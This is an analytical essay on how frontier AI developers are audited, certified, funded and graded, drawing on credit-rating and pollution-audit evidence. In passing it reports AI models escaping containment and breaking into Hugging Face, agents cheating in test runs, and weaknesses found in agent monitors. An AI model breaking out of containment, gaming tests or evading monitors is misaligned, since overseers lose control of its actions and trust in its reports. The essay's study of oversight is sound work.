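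The minimalist version is of very little use to outsiders. Board minutes can show that Larkfield's directors discussed a biological-weapons test, but not that anyone ran it. The company could also schedule the review for a time when it expected to pass. Such a review would arguably not even satisfy the White House accord, which concerns whether controls are operating as intended.

The comprehensive version is much better, although Larkfield might release several models in the year between reviews. Homewood and colleagues consider tying reviews to releases instead, but expect companies to resist anything that might delay a launch. For the most capable models, that delay seems worth accepting, because a review done after a release can't prevent it.

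### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers the organisation's management system, meaning its policies, division of responsibilities, and routines for assessing risks and correcting faults. A certification firm audits the management system and, if it conforms, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with shorter checks in between.

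At least three of the six companies that signed the accord have a certificate. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, had certified it. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists a certified system that covers its consumer and business products and its models. Google Cloud also has an accredited certificate, but readers would have to check its scope to see whether it covers Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models. Microsoft, which didn't sign the accord, announced certification for two products, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.

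A certificate is decent evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risks and follows a procedure for handling them. But the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A cautious developer and a reckless one could both pass if each followed its own procedures. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came 18 months after Anthropic was certified. That is a good reason not to read the certificate as a safety label for Claude, though it doesn't mean that Schellman made a mistake, since a company can manage its risks and still have accidents.

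### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which an accountant writes under rules from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Journal of Accountancy (2026) describes SOC reports as examinations of service companies' controls over customer data. In a "Type 2" report, the accountant checks how the controls worked over a period of months, not just on one day.

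A clean SOC 2 report would give a hospital reason to believe that Larkfield protects the files the hospital uploads, but it wouldn't show how Larkfield's model responds to a request for a nerve agent recipe. Coverage also varies by product. OpenAI's report applies to its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, and to business versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which standards cover each business product.

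AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, covers some of what SOC 2 leaves out. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and data protection. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard, an auditor examines the agent's code, settings and logs, while AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. Schellman (2026), the first firm to become an AIUC-1 auditor, says that the test scenarios come from real incidents and that AIUC repeats the testing every quarter.

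In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC began offering SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 certification together. They call the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It should suit a company like Fieldguide, which sells agents to accounting firms and already had a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when it added AIUC-1 in May (Fieldguide, 2026). But for a frontier developer, "comprehensive" overstates its coverage. Larkfield could pass both parts with its billing assistant even if no one examined a far more capable model that it uses only internally.

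AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to check that the certified version is the one they will use. He also advises them to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Sellers can pass some of the controls on safety and on harm to society with paperwork alone.

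Zeltser worries most that AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That is a real incentive that most certifiers lack. Its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself, and it doesn't extend to harms the policies exclude.

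### Passing a weak standard

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, has a framework that promises to pause development if a model could give a novice serious help in making a pathogen. In March, early tests suggest that the next model might. In April, Larkfield changes "will pause" to "will consider pausing". In May, a reviewer checks the company against the current text and finds full compliance. Outside graders have reported that real developers weakened their pause commitments.

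Companies also have honest reasons to revise their frameworks. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI called its risk thresholds "speculative" and said they "will keep being refined", which was a fair description of the science. A reviewer who sees a softer threshold therefore can't easily tell whether the company learned something or backed away from its commitment.

Compliance reviews can still expose broken promises, such as Larkfield's missing biological-weapons test, which no outsider would otherwise have known about. But some promises are worded so that nothing the company does could break them. Homewood and colleagues quote one from Anthropic's 2025 framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. And if the public learns only that a review took place, any broken promises it found stay secret.

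Reviews could even make frameworks worse, because a company that expects a strict check has a reason to promise less. I expect some of this to happen, but a company can only weaken a published framework in public, where anyone can compare the old and new texts, whereas it can skip a test in secret.

Reviews would therefore lead some developers to weaken their safety commitments openly instead of failing to meet them without outsiders knowing. That is an improvement, provided that customers, journalists or legislators notice the change and react to it.

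A few simple rules would make it easier to notice when a company weakens its promises. The reviewer should judge the company against every version of the framework in force since the last review, and the published summary should list each change that weakened a promise. The summary should also name the promises that were too vague to check, as Homewood and colleagues suggest. They would like companies to replace optional clauses with commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that". These rules don't set a minimum, which would require someone other than the developer to write part of the standard, whether an industry body, an independent group of experts or a legislature.

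### Process and outcome standards

A standard can set out what developers must do or what they must achieve. ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, because a company passes by following procedures. A rule that an agent may cheat in no more than 5% of Gray Swan's runs would be an outcome standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 4.1%, would pass, and Gemini 4 Neon would fail.

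Outcome standards let developers find the cheapest way to meet the target, and a developer with good paperwork but bad results still fails. They also give developers a reason to train models for the test. Four of the five evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index are public, so a developer could prepare a model for those questions without making it much safer in other situations. Keeping questions secret and replacing them regularly reduces the problem.

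Rare failures are harder to test for. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without failing. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three million clean runs, all of them similar to real use. Nobody knows how to write that many realistic tests for a catastrophe that depends on an unusual attacker or situation.

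Process standards can cover such risks, much as INPO's inspections do for nuclear plants, but it may be unclear whether the process works. For example, a committee could comply with a standard by meeting every month and keeping perfect minutes, even if it approved everything.

For severe risks, the best option is probably a process standard that includes outcome tests. It might require Larkfield to run a specified biological-weapons test on the exact version it plans to release, and forbid the release if the model scores above a fixed threshold. Larkfield couldn't pass just by discussing the risk, and an auditor could verify each step from the logs.

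## Choosing the assessor and deciding who pays

Even a precise standard leaves close calls to the assessor, such as whether Larkfield, the imaginary developer, ran a realistic enough biological-weapons test or fixed a broken control quickly enough. In most industries, the company under review picks the assessor and pays for the assessment. Economists call this the issuer-pays model, because companies that issue bonds pay for their own credit ratings. Assessors then tend to decide close calls in the company's favor, even if nobody lies.

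### How payment bends judgement

The most obvious pressure on an assessor is the hope of repeat business. Suppose an assessor charges Larkfield $3 million a year and hopes to keep the contract for another five years. If a failing report would end the contract, the assessor would lose $15 million by issuing one, so it has a reason to be lenient even if Larkfield never threatens it. OpenAI promises in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it never makes payment depend on an assessor's results, and California now bans such fees. These rules address direct payment for a favorable result, but a developer can still decline to renew the contract after an unfavorable one.

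Selling consulting to the same client adds to the pressure on an auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A client can also punish an auditor less visibly by cutting its consulting work. If Larkfield dismissed its auditor after a bad report, outsiders might ask why, but few would notice if it cancelled a training course it was buying from the same firm.

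A developer can also shop around for a lenient assessor. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and a perfect assessment would give Larkfield a score of 60. Suppose also that assessors make mistakes, and each one reports 50, 60 or 70 with equal chance. Their scores are right on average, but each assessor has a one in three chance of passing Larkfield.

If Larkfield hires three assessors who work independently and publishes only the best result, it fails only when all three report 50 or 60. The probability of that is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27, so Larkfield passes 19 times in 27, or about 70% of the time. The average score it publishes is 66.7, which is above the pass mark, even though every assessor was honest.

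If Larkfield had to publish all three scores and were judged on their average, it would need at least two 70s and no 50 to pass. The chance of that is 4 in 27, or about 15%. The same three assessors can therefore make the result much more or much less reliable than a single assessor would, depending on who controls publication. A scheme could require developers to register every assessment publicly before it starts, so that readers know how many reports to expect.

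A developer can shop for a lenient assessor by asking around about who is strict. Assessors know this, and a reputation for leniency can bring in new clients.

### What happened in credit ratings

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's grades were lower. After S&P switched, its grades rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The rise came in bonds that were likely to bring larger fees or had weaker credit, where one would expect a conflict of interest to do the most damage. This makes it less likely that S&P had simply decided its earlier grades were too harsh.

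*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions two studies from 2011 that support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their grades for the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's grades for complex securities built from pools of debt. The staff who monitored existing grades were more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two groups' assessments predicted later downgrades.

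The usual defence of the issuer-pays model is that if investors stop believing an agency's ratings, borrowers have no reason to buy them, so the agency has to protect its reputation. Covitz and Harrison (2003), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested this on about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. If an agency favoured the clients it most wanted to keep, it would delay downgrading them, and their bond prices would fall well before the downgrade. Covitz and Harrison did not find this pattern, and concluded that concern for reputation mattered more than the wish to keep clients.

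That result is a good reason not to assume that every paid assessor is corrupt. But it predates the worst grades on mortgage securities, and it concerns ordinary bonds, where investors could catch an overly generous agency by watching prices and defaults. Suppose Larkfield's assessor has a business worth $100 million and would lose all of it if anyone exposed a false pass. With a 20% chance of exposure, a false pass costs $20 million on average, more than the $15 million in future fees. With a 5% chance, it costs only $5 million. Catastrophes from frontier models are rare, so a bad assessment could easily go unexposed for years.

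In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied Fitch's rise as a third large credit rating agency by comparing industries where it gained more business with those where it gained less. Where Fitch gained more, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades, and those grades predicted defaults less accurately. One explanation is that competition reduces an agency's future profits, so it has less to lose if investors stop trusting it.

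This is a problem for schemes that license several private assessors and let developers choose among them. Such a scheme would be safest if assessors competed for contracts from someone other than the developer.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed how auditors were hired and paid, then checked whether the auditors told the truth. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly emissions audit by an auditor they hire and pay. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports.

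Few people trusted the audits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for one, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

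1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

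The researchers also ordered back-checks at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

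The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors. Readings for airborne particles still bunched below the limit more than the back-checks justified, which shows that some cheating continued.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average.) The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

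Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks do little if plants can still choose their auditors, because auditors still gain from being known as lenient. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the work, nor does a higher fee if nobody checks the work. A scheme that copies only the cheapest part might get almost none of the benefit.

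### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives should carry over to AI, because the auditors in Gujarat faced the same temptation as an assessor whom Larkfield hires. Many proposals for AI rely on certifying assessors and rotating them every few years. Gujarat had both rules, and false reports were still common there. Rotation ends an auditor's dependence on one client, but the auditor still wants to appeal to the next one.

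Back-checks are harder in AI. The engineers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same technology, but two AI teams testing the same model can get different results because one wrote better prompts or had more time. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that anyone cheated. The developer may also have changed the model between tests. A sensible back-check would have Larkfield keep an exact copy of the model and the test records, and let a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests under the same conditions. The second team could also reread a random sample of the files and interview notes behind the audit's other findings.

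Random assignment also works better with many auditors. The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, but only a handful of assessors can examine a frontier developer in depth, and they specialise. Experts in biology, for example, would be the wrong people to judge how well Larkfield guards its models against theft. A scheme could still draw at random from the qualified teams in each specialty, or have someone other than the developer choose.

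The biggest difference is enforcement. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of the plants in the study at least once, so plants had a strong reason to clean up once the regulator was going to see accurate readings. The White House accord has no penalties, so copying the audit reforms might make reports on AI developers more truthful without making the developers much safer. The pool also held money raised for research, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies would agree to fund one themselves.

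### How AI assessors get their money

An AI assessor can refuse a developer's money and still depend on its goodwill. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. That month OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to examine how its models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. METR took no payment for the work.

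METR gets most of its funding from foundations and wealthy individuals. The British government's AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its earlier policy, which its founder, Beth Barnes, described in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, allowed donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, but kept them below half of METR's funding.

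METR accepts extensive free use of AI companies' models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has acknowledged that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. No law yet requires a developer to give any particular evaluator access. One interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said of AI companies that evaluators "have to stay on their good side", and blamed that problem for short testing windows and limited access.

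SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such tests, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. A developer that controls how long an assessor has access can limit what the assessor finds, even if it pays the assessor nothing.

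An assessor that depends on developers for access can still criticise them. In March and October 2026, METR published accounts of new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. These findings are useful and count in METR's favour. But both companies had given the testers access to look for weaknesses, and a report that one of them should delay a profitable release would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

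Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises the older problem of assessors having other business with the companies they assess. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies would form a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that an Accenture team would work inside the company as evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

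Accenture doesn't need the evaluation fees. It had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year and has some 9,000 clients. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of that revenue each year. The more serious conflict is that Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt Claude. If its evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they could hurt their colleagues' sales. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this.

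On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. At a minimum, they wanted evaluators that frontier companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that take no reward linked to their findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but agrees that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026). METR appears to meet all three conditions, but the conditions don't cover its need for access.

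Other assessors depend on investors or on a few donors. Vals AI, a company that builds tests of how well models do particular jobs, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Its investors will want a return, so its incentives will depend on who its customers are. Businesses choosing between models have more reason than model developers to want accurate scores. If developers provide most of the revenue, Vals AI has the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency.

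The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) develops methods for auditing frontier developers and plans pilot audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, co-founder Miles Brundage names its donors and says that none provides a majority of its money. The donors include the foundation Coefficient Giving, several current and former employees of frontier developers, and two organisations that could gain from AVERI's success: Fathom, which promotes laws to create licensed AI assessors, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells certification and insurance. AVERI wants insurers to take audits into account when they set prices. That may well be good policy, but one of its donors sells such insurance.

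Philanthropic funding can be concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, received a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone (Epoch AI, *Funders*). When one foundation supports several assessors, they might all hesitate to publish something it would dislike, even if none of them takes money from a developer.

### Staff who move, and the shares they keep

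Few people know how to assess a frontier model, and many of them learned at the companies they now assess. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR, partly because she thought the field needed a neutral evaluator. Brundage also used to work at OpenAI. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some staff from AI labs, and that some people who worked directly on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met during their careers.

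Barring AI developers' former employees from assessment work would exclude much of the available talent, including people who know where to look for problems. The greater risk is probably that assessors will later take jobs at the companies they assess. Someone who hopes to work at a company next year has a reason not to annoy its managers now, and a large salary offer can be worth more than any assessment fee. A scheme could forbid staff to join a company for a year after assessing it, and pay them enough to make the restriction tolerable. It should also keep people from reviewing systems they helped to build.

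Shares create a more direct conflict. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and still owns $2 million of Larkfield stock from an earlier job. A report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost that person $100,000, or half a year's salary. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell such shares until some time has passed, so ordering them to sell may not work.

An assessor who owns shares in Larkfield could stay out of any assessment of the company until they no longer hold the shares. But Larkfield's shareholders also gain when a rival does badly, so the assessor shouldn't grade the rival either. That might leave a former Larkfield employee with little to assess for a year or two, and general research on testing methods would be a better use of the time. Only disclosing the shares is easier, but readers then have to guess how much the shares affected the result.

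### Who should pay

Every source of money gives the assessor a reason to please somebody:

| Who pays | Likely bias | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Leniency, to win the next contract | An outside body that chooses the assessor; back-checks |
| A pool filled by developers | Leniency towards the industry as a whole | A compulsory levy; a board that developers don't control |
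| Philanthropy | Attention to the risks that donors care about | Many donors; no grants tied to findings |
| Insurers | Neglect of harms that policies don't cover | Wide cover and clear liability for harm |
| Government | Findings that suit current policy | A protected budget; a right to publish |

A pool is the closest of these to the Gujarat design. In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed that each leading developer pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

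The sums look affordable. Six contributions of $10 million each would nearly match the commitments METR raised in its record half-year. But capital spending is a poor basis for the levy, because a developer that rents its computers would pay much less than one that builds its own data centres. A levy on total computing spending would be fairer.

The pool would still depend on the developers as a group, though no longer on any single company. If contributions were voluntary, developers could threaten to leave after a string of bad reports. A legal duty to pay would remove that threat. The pool's managers might also avoid a conclusion that embarrassed every contributor, such as that nobody's monitoring works well enough. Outside money for some of the back-checks would make them less reluctant to reach such a conclusion.

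Philanthropy suits work that developers would rather not fund, such as unsolicited ratings. It can start quickly and needs only the donor's agreement. But people who give to AI safety often do so because they already think the danger is great, so they might reward an alarming finding more than a reassuring one. Donations can also stop, which makes them an unreliable way to fund assessments that companies must undergo every year.

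Insurers have the same reason to want accurate reports on AI developers as they do in the nuclear and car industries, but only for harms they can price and afford to cover. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks could be global and affect many clients at once, unlike most car accidents. An insurer that capped its payout at $100 million would have no financial reason to care whether an accident cost $1 billion or $100 billion, so its assessors might concentrate on risks that lead to small, frequent claims.

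Governments can pay for work that has no commercial customer and, unlike other possible assessors, can compel developers to give access. But a government may want its own country's companies to win, or may be a large customer of the developer it is assessing. Its budget can change after an election. These are reasons to give a public assessor some protection from ministers and to let other assessors check its work.

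For frontier developers, a compulsory pool looks best, with an independent body choosing the assessors and back-checks funded separately. None of this will exist by 31 December 2026, the deadline for companies that signed the accord to hire their auditors. They will probably choose and pay the auditors themselves. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on those companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping".

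A few contract terms would reduce a developer's influence over the auditor it pays. The developer could appoint the auditor for a fixed three-year term, with no renewal and no right to cancel over a bad report. It could pay each year's fee in advance, buy nothing else from the firm, and publicly announce the appointment and any early termination. The auditor might still be lenient to attract other developers as clients, so the contract should also let a second team, which the developer neither chooses nor pays, repeat a randomly selected part of the audit.

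## Grading companies from public evidence and questionnaires

A grader that works from public documents doesn't need a developer's money or permission, so it avoids the conflicts of interest that come with a paying client. But the developer decides most of what the grader sees. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a good test of the method, because it covers whole companies and publishes nearly all its evidence. The institute is a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies, and no company scored higher than a C+.

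### The AI Safety Index step by step

1. The institute picks companies that have, or recently had, some of the most capable models and that keep investing in new ones. It consulted the Arena leaderboard of 11 April 2026, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date but stayed in for one more edition.
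2. Staff collect facts on 37 indicators from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They stopped collecting on 3 June.
3. Companies can add information through a survey, which the institute sent out on 20 April. It asks about things that companies seldom publish, such as protection for whistleblowers and the terms on which outsiders test models. The institute prints the answers in full.
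4. Seven reviewers, all volunteers, read the evidence. Each one grades the domains that match their expertise and gives every company a letter for each of those domains.
5. The institute turns the letters into numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+ and so on down to 0 for an F. The average of the reviewers' grades is the company's score for that domain.
6. The average of the six domain scores is the overall score, so each domain counts for a sixth.

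| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, inside and outside the company |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The quality of the published framework |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling models that match or exceed human abilities |
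| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, lobbying |

Each indicator is a sheet of facts about the nine companies and has no score. The sheet on rewards for finding flaws, for example, records that Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that reliably gets past its safeguards, while xAI's programme excludes problems with model behaviour. Reviewers compare these facts with a written scale. In Risk Assessment, a B requires robust tests and at least some outside review, and an F means no credible assessment exists. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters, and no formula converts the facts into a grade.

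### The July 2026 results

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
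| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades for learning what is wrong. The reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that none ran controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after employees had been using it widely for some time, so any danger from that internal use would have come before the outside results.

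The most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if a model came close to certain danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced a firm commitment with one to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently, and Google removed the pause commitments that earlier versions of its framework contained. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow down or pause, but only if developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

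The companies have a reasonable argument for stopping only if their competitors do, because a careful developer that stops alone would lose customers to less careful ones that carry on. But if every developer waits for the others, no one stops, and the reviewers think such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. Readers can check this finding against the published frameworks.

The same four companies have the four best grades for Safety Frameworks, partly because four of the other five have published no framework and so had no such pledge to weaken. But a customer who saw only the grade would not learn that the company had just weakened its pledge.

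### How much a letter can hide

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 and a C+ in December 2025. The following July, OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. (One sentence in the full July report still lists the grade as a C+, but the tables list it as a C.) Google's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C.

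A fall of 0.03 is so small that OpenAI could have lost its plus without changing its practices. If five reviewers grade each domain, 30 letter grades go into OpenAI's score, and changing three of them from C+ to C would lower it by 0.03. The panel had also changed in the meantime, with two reviewers leaving and one joining, and Current Harms had gained two indicators.

The institute also appears to round scores down. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ although a B- starts at 2.7, and xAI's 0.65 is an F although a D- starts at 0.7. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+, and the number of failing companies reported in headlines would drop from three to one, Mistral.

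The 0.69 gap between Google and Meta is far too large for any of this to explain. A sensible reader would treat the top three as one group, place Meta some way behind them, and give little weight to the order among the rest.

### Changing the weights

The institute gives each domain a sixth of the total, but other weightings are just as defensible. Outsiders can't recompute the totals exactly because the institute publishes domain results only as letters. If it also rounds those down, a C- means a score of at least 1.7 and less than 2.0, and the published total limits what the other five domain scores can add up to.

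A reader who cares mainly about harm that AI is already doing might count Current Harms for half the total and each other domain for a tenth. Meta would then drop from fourth place to sixth. It has a D- in Current Harms and would score between 1.07 and 1.19, while Z.ai and Alibaba, which have a C-, would both score between 1.20 and 1.33.

A reader who worries only about future catastrophes might leave out Current Harms. That would help xAI, which has an F in that category. Its score would be between 0.64 and 0.78, about level with Z.ai (0.66 to 0.72) and Alibaba (0.64 to 0.70), and the letter grades aren't precise enough to determine which of the three comes first.

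The top three keep their order in both cases. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google's, so only very lopsided weights would change their order. Anyone can quickly check a league table this way, and if one company is ahead in every domain, there is little point in arguing about the weights.

### Grading disclosure alone

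The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much developers disclose about their main models, not whether they are careful. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, ranging from the data and computing power used to build a model to its effects on the economy.

The criteria are specific enough that an outsider can usually see why a company lost a point. One indicator covers whether developers that collect training data from the web name their crawler (the program that fetches the pages) and explain how website owners can opt out. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral a zero for this. Mistral described a program that visits pages when a user asks a question, but that program doesn't gather training data.

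For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. 30% agreed, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six others, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and used an AI agent to look for documents they had missed. Companies could then discuss their scores with the researchers. Those that wrote their own reports and engaged more scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much work a company is willing to put into it.

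Scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM. The average was 41, down from 58 under the easier criteria of 2024. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may well ask more questions than consumers do. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little to gain from an excellent one. If that is right, a ranking will improve the worst performers more than the rest.

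IBM scored 95, which shows that a developer can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. The score measures disclosure, so it isn't evidence that IBM's models are safer than Anthropic's.

### Recording facts without a grade

An assessor can also publish facts about companies' products without scoring them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 45 entries for each of 30 widely used AI agents, or 1,350 in all. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

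A second person checked all 1,350 entries, and the two had to settle differences on only 37. Factual entries like these are much easier to agree on than grades, but readers have to work out for themselves which blanks matter.

Staufer and colleagues also write "none" when they have confirmed that a safeguard is absent, and "none found" when they saw no public sign of it. Most published grades would be fairer if the graders made the same distinction.

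Several other outside groups assess developers. The non-profit SaferAI ranks published safety frameworks, and UC Berkeley released a risk-management assessment in April 2026. The AI Safety Index's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two about a company is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments.

### Why graders disagree

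Investors have had this problem for years with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that sell such ratings. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 0 would mean the ratings were unrelated and 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Credit rating agencies agree much more closely.

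They then split the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope accounts for 38%. One agency counts lobbying, say, and another ignores it.
- Measurement accounts for 56%. Two agencies both rate labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
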